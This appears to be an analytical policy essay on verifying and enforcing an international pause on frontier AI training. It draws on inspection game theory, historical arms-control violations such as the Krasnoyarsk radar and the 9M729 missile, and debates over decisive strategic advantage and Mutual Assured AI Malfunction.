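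A verifier would also have to divide its inspectors among several companies or countries. According to *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, which analyses the case of two inspected parties, the best division depends on whether extra effort brings diminishing or increasing returns. Suppose the verifier has ten inspector-days for two companies. If five days at a company give a 60% chance of detecting a violation and ten days give 80%, the verifier should spend five days at each. Spending all ten days at one company chosen at random would lower a violator's chance of being caught to 40%. But if five days give a 20% chance and ten give 80%, the random choice is better, because it raises a violator's chance of being caught from 20% to 40%.

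Each extra chip checked in a random sample adds less to the chance of detection than the one before, so a verifier should normally spread such checks over all companies. A forensic examination of a data centre's records, however, may reveal little until it is nearly complete, so the verifier could choose one company at random and examine its records thoroughly.

The models are least realistic when two rivals inspect each other. They usually assume a verifier that wants compliance, but a rival government may gain from exposing a violation. In the original example by Kolokoltsov and colleagues, the inspector's payoff is 1 for a caught violation and −2 for a missed one. If the inspector commits to inspecting just over two-thirds of the time, it deters violations and expects a payoff of about −0.67. If it inspects slightly less often, the inspected party violates and the inspector expects a payoff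 of about 0. A government with these payoffs would do better to let its rival cheat and catch it about two-thirds of the time than to deter it.

A treaty could reduce this temptation by fixing the inspection probability and letting both sides watch the random draw. It could also give the job to an international body that gains nothing from finding a violation. The two governments would still have to decide how to respond to a confirmed finding, and each would know that the other could answer an accusation with one of its own.

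## What happened after past treaty violations were detected

Most of the models so far assume that a confirmed violation brings a response. Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, questioned this assumption in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection – What?" He argued that violators fear the reaction to being caught, so even a state that expects detection will cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Brad Roberts, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, 2001).

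Iklé thought democracies had several reasons to ignore violations. Punishing a violator might endanger other policies that seemed more promising, some citizens would oppose any military response as a step towards nuclear war, and the public would soon forget the violation. A government that wanted to deter cheating had to show that it would pay for more weapons and risk a faster arms race.

He also distinguished restoring the military situation that would have existed without the treaty from going further and punishing the violator. Restoration alone deters poorly, because the violator can reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the earlier formula, a violator that would be just as well off without the treaty has a loss L of zero, so its deterrence threshold is 100%. In Gan's game, the threat of restarting the race is enough only because each country values a mutual pause 1.5 more than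 a race.

### Three violations

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country's territory, facing outward. In July 1983, an American satellite photographed a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. Analysts concluded that work on the ten-storey structure had been under way for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The United States raised the matter with Moscow that year and included it in a public list of Soviet violations in January 1984.

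The Soviet government replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. It halted construction in October 1987, and in September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar. A month later, his foreign minister admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar broke the treaty and that the leadership had known this for some time (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). The newspaper had earlier expected the radar to start operating in 1987.

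The INF Treaty's most serious dispute concerned the 9M729, a Russian ground-launched cruise missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) dates the first tests to 2008. The Obama administration told Congress of its concerns in late 2011, raised them with Russia in May 2013 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014. Russia finished testing the missile by 2015 and began deploying it in December 2016. A year later, the Trump administration announced economic measures and research on an American missile of the same kind. By the time the treaty ended in August 2019, Russia had at least 100 of the missiles.

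North Korea's case moved faster at first. In 1992, North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. The agency's chemical analysis that summer suggested that the country had separated plutonium several times, probably starting in 1989, and so had plutonium it had not declared. In February 1993, the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in April the agency's board reported it to the UN Security Council. In October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and new reactors. The freeze collapsed after eight years, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

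| | Krasnoyarsk radar | 9M729 missile | North Korean plutonium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation began | Several years before 1983 | 2008, with the first tests | About 1989 |
| First detected | July 1983 | Tests seen in 2008, recognised as a violation by late 2011 | Mid-1992 |
| Public accusation | January 1984 | July 2014 | April 1993 |
| Outcome | Soviet agreement to dismantle, September 1989 | End of the treaty, August 2019 | Temporary freeze, October 1994 |
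| Time from detection to outcome | 6 years | Nearly 8 years after recognition | Just over 2 years |

Only the Soviet Union permanently reversed its violation. Roberts found in 2001 that violators had rarely returned to compliance without a change of regime. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, calls the response to violations "probably the weakest aspect" of verification.

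### What took the time

With the 9M729, the first delay was in recognising the violation, because the INF Treaty allowed some tests on land of missiles meant for ships and aircraft. Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, told Congress that the United States saw the tests in 2008 but learned only later in the series that the missile was meant for a launcher on land. Two Republican senators asked whether the administration had instead kept quiet to protect New START, which the Senate approved in December 2010. Slow analysis could explain the wait until 2011, but not the further 18 months before the United States raised the matter with Russia.

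The wording of the ABM Treaty also left room for argument. Moscow proposed a definition of the country's "periphery" that would have made the Krasnoyarsk radar legal. Three members of Congress visited the site in 1987 and doubted that the radar would be much use for tracking objects in space, which weakened the Soviet claim that this was its purpose. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, think it helped that both sides at least agreed on the facts. The radar was hard to deny once visitors had seen it, whereas a training run leaves nothing comparable to inspect unless the chips keep records.

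Protecting intelligence sources caused further delay. The United States didn't publicly name the 9M729 until late 2017, more than three years after its accusation, and Russia did not admit that the missile existed until then. US officials say they had privately given Russia enough detail to identify it, including the coordinates of tests. But Russia kept asking for more, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence interpreted as an attempt to learn how the United States had found out. Publishing evidence may therefore make the next violation harder to detect, because it can reveal how the verifier detected the last one.

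Secrecy also made it harder to persuade allies. In the House Armed Services Committee hearing *INF Withdrawal and the Future of Arms Control* (2019), Alexander Vershbow, a former deputy head of NATO, said that allies fully accepted the charge only after the United States showed them more sensitive evidence. He thought protecting sources had "got in the way of an allied consensus". Allies may also have little at stake. According to Roberts, Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's.

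Governments also worried about losing the treaty. In 1988, five years after a satellite found the Krasnoyarsk radar, US agencies were still arguing over whether to declare a "material breach", a violation serious enough to justify suspending the treaty. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department had opposed the declaration. A Pentagon-led study of possible responses was unfinished that autumn.

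This patience arguably worked with the Krasnoyarsk radar. The United States stayed in the ABM Treaty but warned Moscow that the Senate might reject START while the radar stood, and Gorbachev wanted START. The Obama administration also hoped to save the INF Treaty in its dispute with Russia over the 9M729 missile, but Russia had long complained about that treaty and had less reason to comply.

Sometimes a government wants to make an accusation. Ronald Reagan's administration took only six months to publicise the Krasnoyarsk radar, and Podvig and Woolf note that the charge helped the administration defend its missile defence programme, which was incompatible with the same treaty. The difference between six months and several years therefore reflects the accusers' politics as much as the evidence.

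### The missile with a red box

START barred each side from adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007, Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. A new type was supposed to differ visibly from the old one, but this missile was essentially identical. The treaty's joint commission settled the matter that December by agreeing that Russia would mark the launcher with paint and attach a red box to the missile's container, so that inspectors could tell the two types apart.

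Podvig and Woolf write that both sides apparently knew the missile could count as a violation, so the red box did not clear up a mistaken suspicion. They add that it was arguably a militarily significant violation, since the missile let Russia deploy hundreds of extra warheads. The United States chose not to pursue it. In a model, this case would have a detection probability of 100% and a punishment probability of zero.

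The commission at least prevented a dispute that neither government wanted, and such bodies have settled many smaller questions about compliance. The charge over Soviet nuclear tests is a better example of a false alarm, though the United States took two years to withdraw it after direct measurements showed it was wrong.

The United States showed similar restraint after Russia suspended New START in 2023. Schneider (2026), in *The INF Treaty and New START*, complains that the United States kept to the treaty's limits until they expired in February 2026, although the State Department has since said that Russia probably exceeded them more than once. Schneider sees this restraint as credulity, but it could also mean that Washington thought the extra warheads made little difference.

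### Putting years into the models

The response delay in the models runs from the finding until the response takes away the violator's gain, so an accusation alone doesn't end it. For the Krasnoyarsk radar, the delay lasted at least until construction stopped, more than four years after detection. For the 9M729 missile, it never ended, because Russia kept the missiles.

The table combines delays of this length with the earlier rate of 0.15 findings a month. The breakout times are Gan's initial estimate of twelve months, Plan A's ten years, and the six years left in the earlier example after allowing for leaked algorithms.

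| Response delay | Chance of timely detection, 12-month breakout | Six-year breakout | Ten-year breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 81% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 6 months | 59% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 2 years | None | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 6 years | None | None | Over 99% |
| 8 years | None | None | 97% |

If breakout takes a year, even the two years it took to freeze North Korea's programme would be too long, and better monitoring could not help. If it takes a decade, governments could be as slow as they were over the 9M729 and still have a good chance of responding in time. So the disagreement over breakout time is also about whether governments have to act faster than they have in the past.

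Using a single average delay can understate deterrence. Suppose a government is equally likely to respond in three months or in two years. The average is 13.5 months, which is too late to stop a twelve-month breakout. But a three-month response would leave nine months to find the project, with a 74% chance of success. Since the fast response happens half the time, the overall chance of finding the project in time is 37%. This is slightly above the 32% threshold in Gan's game, so a violator that can't predict how quickly its rival will act might still be deterred.

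### Would governments hurry if more were at stake?

One objection to using these delays as evidence is that the violations didn't matter much, so governments saw no urgent danger and could spend years talking. The Krasnoyarsk radar could not have done much to defend Soviet territory, and Podvig and Woolf conclude that the United States needed no particular countermeasure. James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, said the 9M729 gave Russia no "significant military advantage", although he also called it a threat to US forces and allies. Many Cold War limits were close to what each side would have built anyway, which left little to gain by breaking them.

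This probably explains part of the delay. But the RS-24 was arguably more significant than either the radar or the 9M729, and it brought no accusation. North Korea's plutonium was plainly dangerous, and it led only to a freeze that didn't last. Higher stakes give a government more reason to act, but they also make confrontation more dangerous, especially with a nuclear-armed rival. A secret training run might not look urgent either, because nobody could be sure what the model would be able to do.

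The sample is also biased towards famous disputes. Paula DeSutter, who once headed verification at the State Department, told the House Armed Services Committee that Russia often corrected its conduct under the INF Treaty without admitting a violation. The typical response delay is therefore probably much shorter than six years. But she also said that states tend to correct honest mistakes when challenged, but not deliberate violations. A covert training project would be deliberate, so the slow cases are the better guide.

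### Deciding the response in advance

States could shorten the delay by agreeing on responses before anyone cheats. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included such a response, known as snapback. If a participant reported a serious breach to the Security Council, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in July 2019, a year after the United States left it. Britain, France and Germany waited until August 2025, six years later, to trigger snapback. The sanctions returned the following month, though Russia and China disputed their validity.

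Proposals for AI agreements have covered detecting violations in more detail than responding to them. Scher and colleagues suggest economic sanctions for countries reluctant to join, and expect a coalition led by the United States and China to be strong enough to suppress dangerous AI development elsewhere. This does not resolve the harder case, in which the United States or China cheats. The two countries would initially run the governing council together, and the accused government would be very unlikely to vote to punish itself. In Gan's game, the leader responds by restarting its own programme, which does not require a vote.

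False alarms would also trigger an automatic response, and in the earlier example they outnumbered real ones when the verifier acted on any single source. A treaty could therefore require mild, reversible steps after the first alarm, such as a short-notice inspection, and save heavier ones for a second. It could also let the other side act if the accused state refused the inspection, so nobody would have to prove what was inside the building or reveal an intelligence source.

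Suppose a treaty gave the accused state 14 days to admit inspectors, after which its rival could resume training, and the rival then needed four months to catch up. The total delay would be about four and a half months. With a twelve-month breakout and 0.15 findings a month, the chance of detection in time would be about 68%, but zero if the rival's government spent a year deciding what to do. The deadline helps only if the rival has kept the chips and staff it needs to restart, and its leaders are willing to resume training when the 14 days are up.

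## Whether penalties can deter when the prize is decisive advantage

A deadline for admitting inspectors deters a state only if it fears how its rival will respond. Some writers think that the first state to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks) would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on everyone else. In their view, a state would value this advantage far more than it feared any penalty, and nobody could punish it once it had won. If they are right, no detection probability that a verifier could achieve will stop a determined state from trying to build superintelligence first.

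### The arithmetic of a growing prize

In the deterrence threshold, G / (G + L), a fixed loss L matters less as the gain G grows. Suppose the harshest penalty available is a loss of 10 units for the cheater. The last column shows the rate of findings needed to reach the threshold if the project took twelve months and the other side could respond at once.

| Gain from success | Deterrence threshold | Findings a month needed |
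|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.06 |
| 100 | 91% | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 0.58 |

As the prize grows, the detection probability needed to deter cheating approaches 100%, but the required rate of findings rises slowly. A prize of 10,000 requires less than three times as many findings as a prize of 100. The rise is slow because the formula for findings assumes that every project is equally easy to find. If instead 5% of secret projects are invisible to all of the verifier's sources, the detection probability can't exceed 95%, and a state will cheat whenever the prize is more than 19 times the loss.

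Late detection also stops deterring if nobody can punish the winner. Suppose a verifier detects 60% of projects before they succeed and another 30% afterwards. If states caught afterwards keep their gain but can still be punished, the verifier deters any state whose gain from success is less than 2.25 times its loss from punishment. If they can't be punished, the limit falls to 1.5 times.

### Would the lead be decisive?

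*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains how a small lead could become decisive through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. If thousands of such systems sped up progress only tenfold, they would fit a decade of development into a year. At that rate, a state that started six months before its rival would be five years of ordinary progress ahead when the rival began.

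They distinguish two levels of advantage. The lesser, such as a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure, might let its owner subdue other states even though their nuclear weapons still worked. The greater, a "strategic monopoly", would also overturn the nuclear balance, for example by revealing where submarines are or stopping every missile. A nuclear-armed rival could still punish a state that had only the lesser advantage.

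James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that AI will produce a strategic monopoly. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) argues that a disarming first strike would need thousands of steps to go right, and that nobody could rehearse it. The other side could respond with decoys, hidden weapons and random movements. If AI made it possible to track missile submarines in the oceans, they could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai. Fearon also points out that nuclear weapons make North Korea quite secure against invasion even though its economy is minuscule beside those of its adversaries, and faster economic growth from AI would not change that.

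These countermeasures take time, which a rival with much better AI might not allow. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, before the last of the twelve missile submarines the United States plans to build had made its first deployment. Fearon's strongest argument is that a leader could hardly be sure an untested disarming strike would work, so even a successful cheater would have reason to fear retaliation. He is less reassuring about coercion that stops short of invasion, although he expects nuclear states to resist it on matters they consider vital.

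In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney give two more reasons why a lead might not be decisive. China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote, and they thought it could very likely steal a leading American model if it wanted to. A defender of *Superintelligence Strategy* replied that capability matters more than time, and that a short lead could become a large gap in capability if AI research accelerated.

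Even a wide gap may close again. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes early leads that reinforce themselves from those that bring only temporary gains. Much also depends on how quickly armed forces adopt the technology. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on "the assimilation process".

One critic of Plan A argues that a state that secretly trained a superior model would normally have to build factories, robots and more chips before it could win a war. Other states would probably notice this build-up, so detection could still come in time after training had finished. The critic adds that Plan A weakens this safeguard, because it would fill the world with robots and data centres that a secretly built AI could help its owner seize.

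### Would the state know what it was gaining?

Whether a state cheats depends on the prize it expects. Pruet and colleagues interviewed national security experts, none of whom was confident they could predict how AI would affect international security. Jack Shanahan, a retired US general, said decision-makers were torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers.

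Doubt about whether cheating would bring decisive advantage lowers a state's expected gain, but a large enough prize can still make deterrence difficult. If a state sees a 10% chance that successful cheating would bring an advantage worth 1,000, and expects nothing otherwise, its expected gain is 100. If being caught would mean a loss of 10, the detection probability needed to deter the state is 91%, compared with 99% if the advantage were certain. That is still very demanding.

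A mistaken belief that decisive advantage is within reach can be as dangerous as a correct one. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders might attack a rival because they feared it was close to a disarming strike, even if such a strike was technically impossible. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports some evidence of this effect from policy exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Participants who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response. If Fearon is right, persuading governments that he is would reduce the temptation to cheat without more inspections.

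### When the prize could destroy the winner

A state that rushes to build superintelligence may lose control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is the most likely result of recursive AI development at full speed. They also fear that governments would accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control rather than fall behind. By contrast, Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million when Manhattan Project physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

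A high enough risk of catastrophe makes cheating unattractive however much a state values control. Suppose that a pause would give each of two states half of the control over the future, with a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that breaking out would give one of them all of it. Half of the control with a 90% chance of survival is worth as much as all of it with a 45% chance, so a state that cares only about control should refuse to break out if it puts the risk above 55%. That risk includes any war the attempt would provoke. But a state acts on its own estimate of the risk, and a government that trusts its own engineers may think the risk is 5% when it is really 60%.

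The danger also restrains a state much less if it doubts that its rival will hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this point by comparing an AI race with a nuclear standoff. In its formula, a nuclear first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π,

where π is the chance of disarming the enemy, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of the attempt. If I is 1, D is 100 and π is 10%, the prize must exceed 910. If the damage doubles, it must exceed 1,810. A state that refrains from striking remains safe, because its own weapons deter the other side.

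A state that holds back from an AI race has no such safety. If its rival succeeds, the rival dominates it, and if the rival loses control of its AI, both are ruined. The model assumes the complete dominance that Fearon disputes, but its point about shared ruin doesn't depend on that assumption.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a more moderate conclusion using a simple game between two countries. Both are likely to speed up if the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk. If the perceived risk is greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. A shared fear of AI therefore makes an agreement easier to keep, but the agreement still needs to be verified.

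### When a caught cheater loses the prize

The earlier arithmetic kept the penalty fixed while the prize grew. In Gan's game, the loss grows too, because a cheater caught in time must return to a dangerous race for the same prize.

Let Z be the value a country places on full control over the future, which Gan sets at 4. With his other inputs unchanged, cheating undetected brings a gain of 0.35Z − 0.7 over complying, and getting caught brings a loss of 0.15Z + 0.9. The deterrence threshold is therefore

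(0.35Z − 0.7) / (0.5Z + 0.2).

The table shows results calculated from Gan's formulas, though he works through only the first row himself. The last column again assumes twelve months to find the project.

| Value of full control | Gain if undetected | Loss if caught | Threshold | Findings a month needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 32% | 0.032 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 54% | 0.064 |
| 20 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 62% | 0.080 |
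| 100 | 34.3 | 15.9 | 68% | 0.096 |

The threshold stays below 70% however large the prize, Z, is. When Z is very large, only the shares of control and the chances of survival matter. A successful cheater gets all the control with an 80% chance of survival, worth 0.8Z. A pause gives half the control with a 90% chance of survival, worth 0.45Z, and a race gives half with a 60% chance, worth 0.3Z. As Z grows, the threshold therefore approaches (0.8 − 0.45) / (0.8 − 0.3), or 70%.

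The five independent sources in the earlier example, with 0.15 findings a month, would be enough to deter cheating in every row unless the project took only one month.

The 70% limit depends on assumptions that nobody has measured. The next table changes one at a time.

| Change to Gan's assumptions | Threshold if control is worth 10 | Limit as its value grows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 70% |
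| Advancing alone carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, not 20% | 20% | 50% |
| A caught cheater keeps a head start and expects 60% of the control | 61% | 80% |
| The cheater expects only 20% of the control in a pause or a race | 79% | 91% |
| A pause, a breakout and a race all carry a 20% risk | 85% | 100% |

The last row shows that the limit reaches 100% if a race is no more dangerous than a pause. A caught cheater then loses very little by returning to the race, and the sceptical argument holds again. The limit also reaches 100% if the cheater keeps enough of a head start to still expect 75% of the control. Denial therefore works only if the other side can take away most of what the cheater has gained. A state that expects little influence under the agreement is also harder to deter, which is a reason to offer both sides terms they value.

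### Would the other side really restart?

These thresholds assume that the victim answers a breakout by restarting its own programme. Gan shows that it will do so only if the control it expects to recover, multiplied by the chance of surviving the race, outweighs the extra expense of development plus the extra danger to everything else it values. In his baseline, the benefit is 1.2 and the expense and danger total 0.8, so the threat to restart is credible.

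If the risk of catastrophe in a race were above 53% instead of 40%, the victim would do better to keep waiting, and a cheater that understood this would have no reason to fear discovery. If full control were worth 10 instead of 4, the victim would restart at any risk below 77%. A larger prize therefore makes the victim more willing to restart, though it also makes cheating more tempting.

In the earlier case, where a race carries an 80% risk, the threat isn't credible until safety research has made a race less dangerous. Gan also tries a milder case, in which the risk is 28%. The victim would then be willing to restart the race even on the first day, but a pause is worth so little more than a race that the two countries would stop paying for monitoring almost at once. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last about five months. In this model, a pause can work only if a race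 is dangerous enough to be worth avoiding but safe enough for the victim to join.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a way for states to respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance without racing. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that makes such a bid can expect the others to disable its project. They would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, and could escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each side refrains from a nuclear attack because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, however, rivals act before the project succeeds, so the threat doesn't depend on being able to punish the winner. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

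The threat works only if rivals can see the project, recognise that it has crossed a line, and stop it in time. If the chances of these three steps were 80%, 70% and 60%, the combined chance would be about 34%. If sabotage made the two sides equal again, as in Gan's game, that would be just enough to deter a state that valued control at 4, but not one that valued it at 10.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, but the Federation of American Scientists' evidence, described earlier, suggests this is too optimistic, particularly for smaller sites. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that even a full view of chips and buildings would be a poor guide to progress, because better algorithms can matter just as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American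 officials with a model that had needed far fewer resources than its US competitors. Observers might also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a country is racing when it is stockpiling chips for a national cloud service.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a state that expects its project to go undetected still has little reason to fear sabotage.

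**Recognising the line.** The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which drafted the treaty with the 16-chip limit, considers unclear red lines the main weakness of MAIM. *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that AI takes over research gradually, so a state can approach full automation in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney make the same objection.

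Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human help would clearly cross the line. They add that deterrence doesn't need precise limits. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice a power grid failure, while outsiders might not notice when a laboratory's last human researchers stopped making decisions.

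MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If an attack destroyed 11% of a project's 10,000 H100s, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 326 days instead of 290. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both projects continued.

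A fast recursion might also be over before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it would take months or years, which would leave time for repeated attacks. They also argue that the threat is useful even against a state that refuses to stop, because that state must spend resources on protection and its refusal reveals its intentions. But a delay of 36 days wouldn't help a rival that needed four months to catch up.

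The saboteur must also consider retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance can itself count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence, though the country under attack may disagree. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if developers learn to protect their projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage, only missile strikes would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

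MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or at their concentration in data centres. A compute agreement could do this by making any large undeclared cluster a violation, whatever it was used for. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect mutual threats to push states towards verification. An agreement and the threat of sabotage could therefore support each other, since the agreement would make the line clearer and sabotage would give states a way to respond without racing.

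The combination would make false alarms far more dangerous, however, because a government that attacked a data centre by mistake could start a war.

Two proposals from RAND rely less on threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. Such measures would reduce what a cheater could gain. If they cut the value of full control from 10 to 4 in Gan's game, the threshold would fall from 54% to 32%, even if monitoring did not improve.

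### Cheating out of fear

A state may also cheat because it suspects that its rival has already begun. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this suspicion to undo any moratorium that lacks verification, because each side, "fearing the other's secret work", would carry on. This can happen even if neither side wants dominance.

In Gan's model, the more a country values control, the more reason it has to fear a rival's breakout. A country that stays paused while its rival breaks out gets a payoff of 0.6 however much it values control, because it ends up with none. If both race, it gets 1.0 when full control is worth 4, and 2.8 when full control is worth 10. Staying paused instead of racing such a rival therefore loses it 0.4 in the first case and 2.2 in the second.

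The next table extends the earlier calculation of how much suspicion an agreement can withstand. It gives the highest probability that the rival cheats at which a country is still better off complying.

| Detection probability, for both sides | Control worth 4 | Control worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 43% | Cheats even if it trusts its rival |
| 60% | 79% | 27% |
| 80% | 93% | 76% |
| 90% | 97% | 90% |

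Monitoring makes a country's own cheating less likely to succeed and gives the country a better chance of discovering its rival's cheating in time to respond. If control is worth 10, a 60% detection probability exceeds the 54% needed for deterrence, but the agreement would still fail if either side thought the other was more than 27% likely to cheat.

AI Frontiers' article describes a spiral of suspicion in which each side reasons that appearing close to superintelligence would lead its rival to attack, and so considers attacking first. Secret preparations for a defensive restart could start a similar spiral, because they would look much like preparations to cheat. Sarah Kreps, in the collection on the AGI race, thinks the greatest danger comes from a long period of uncertainty about what rivals can do, and suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. A pause would prolong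 that period, so it would need to give each side a much clearer view of the other's work than it has today.

Better monitoring also limits the damage from a false alarm. Suppose a country thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is cheating, and its monitoring raises a false alarm for 5% of honest states. If monitoring detects 60% of cheaters, one alarm raises the estimated chance of cheating to 57%. A country that values control at 10 can tolerate only a 27% chance, so it would do better to race. If monitoring detects 80% of cheaters, the alarm raises the estimate to 64%, but the country can tolerate 76%, so it would still do better to comply while it investigates.
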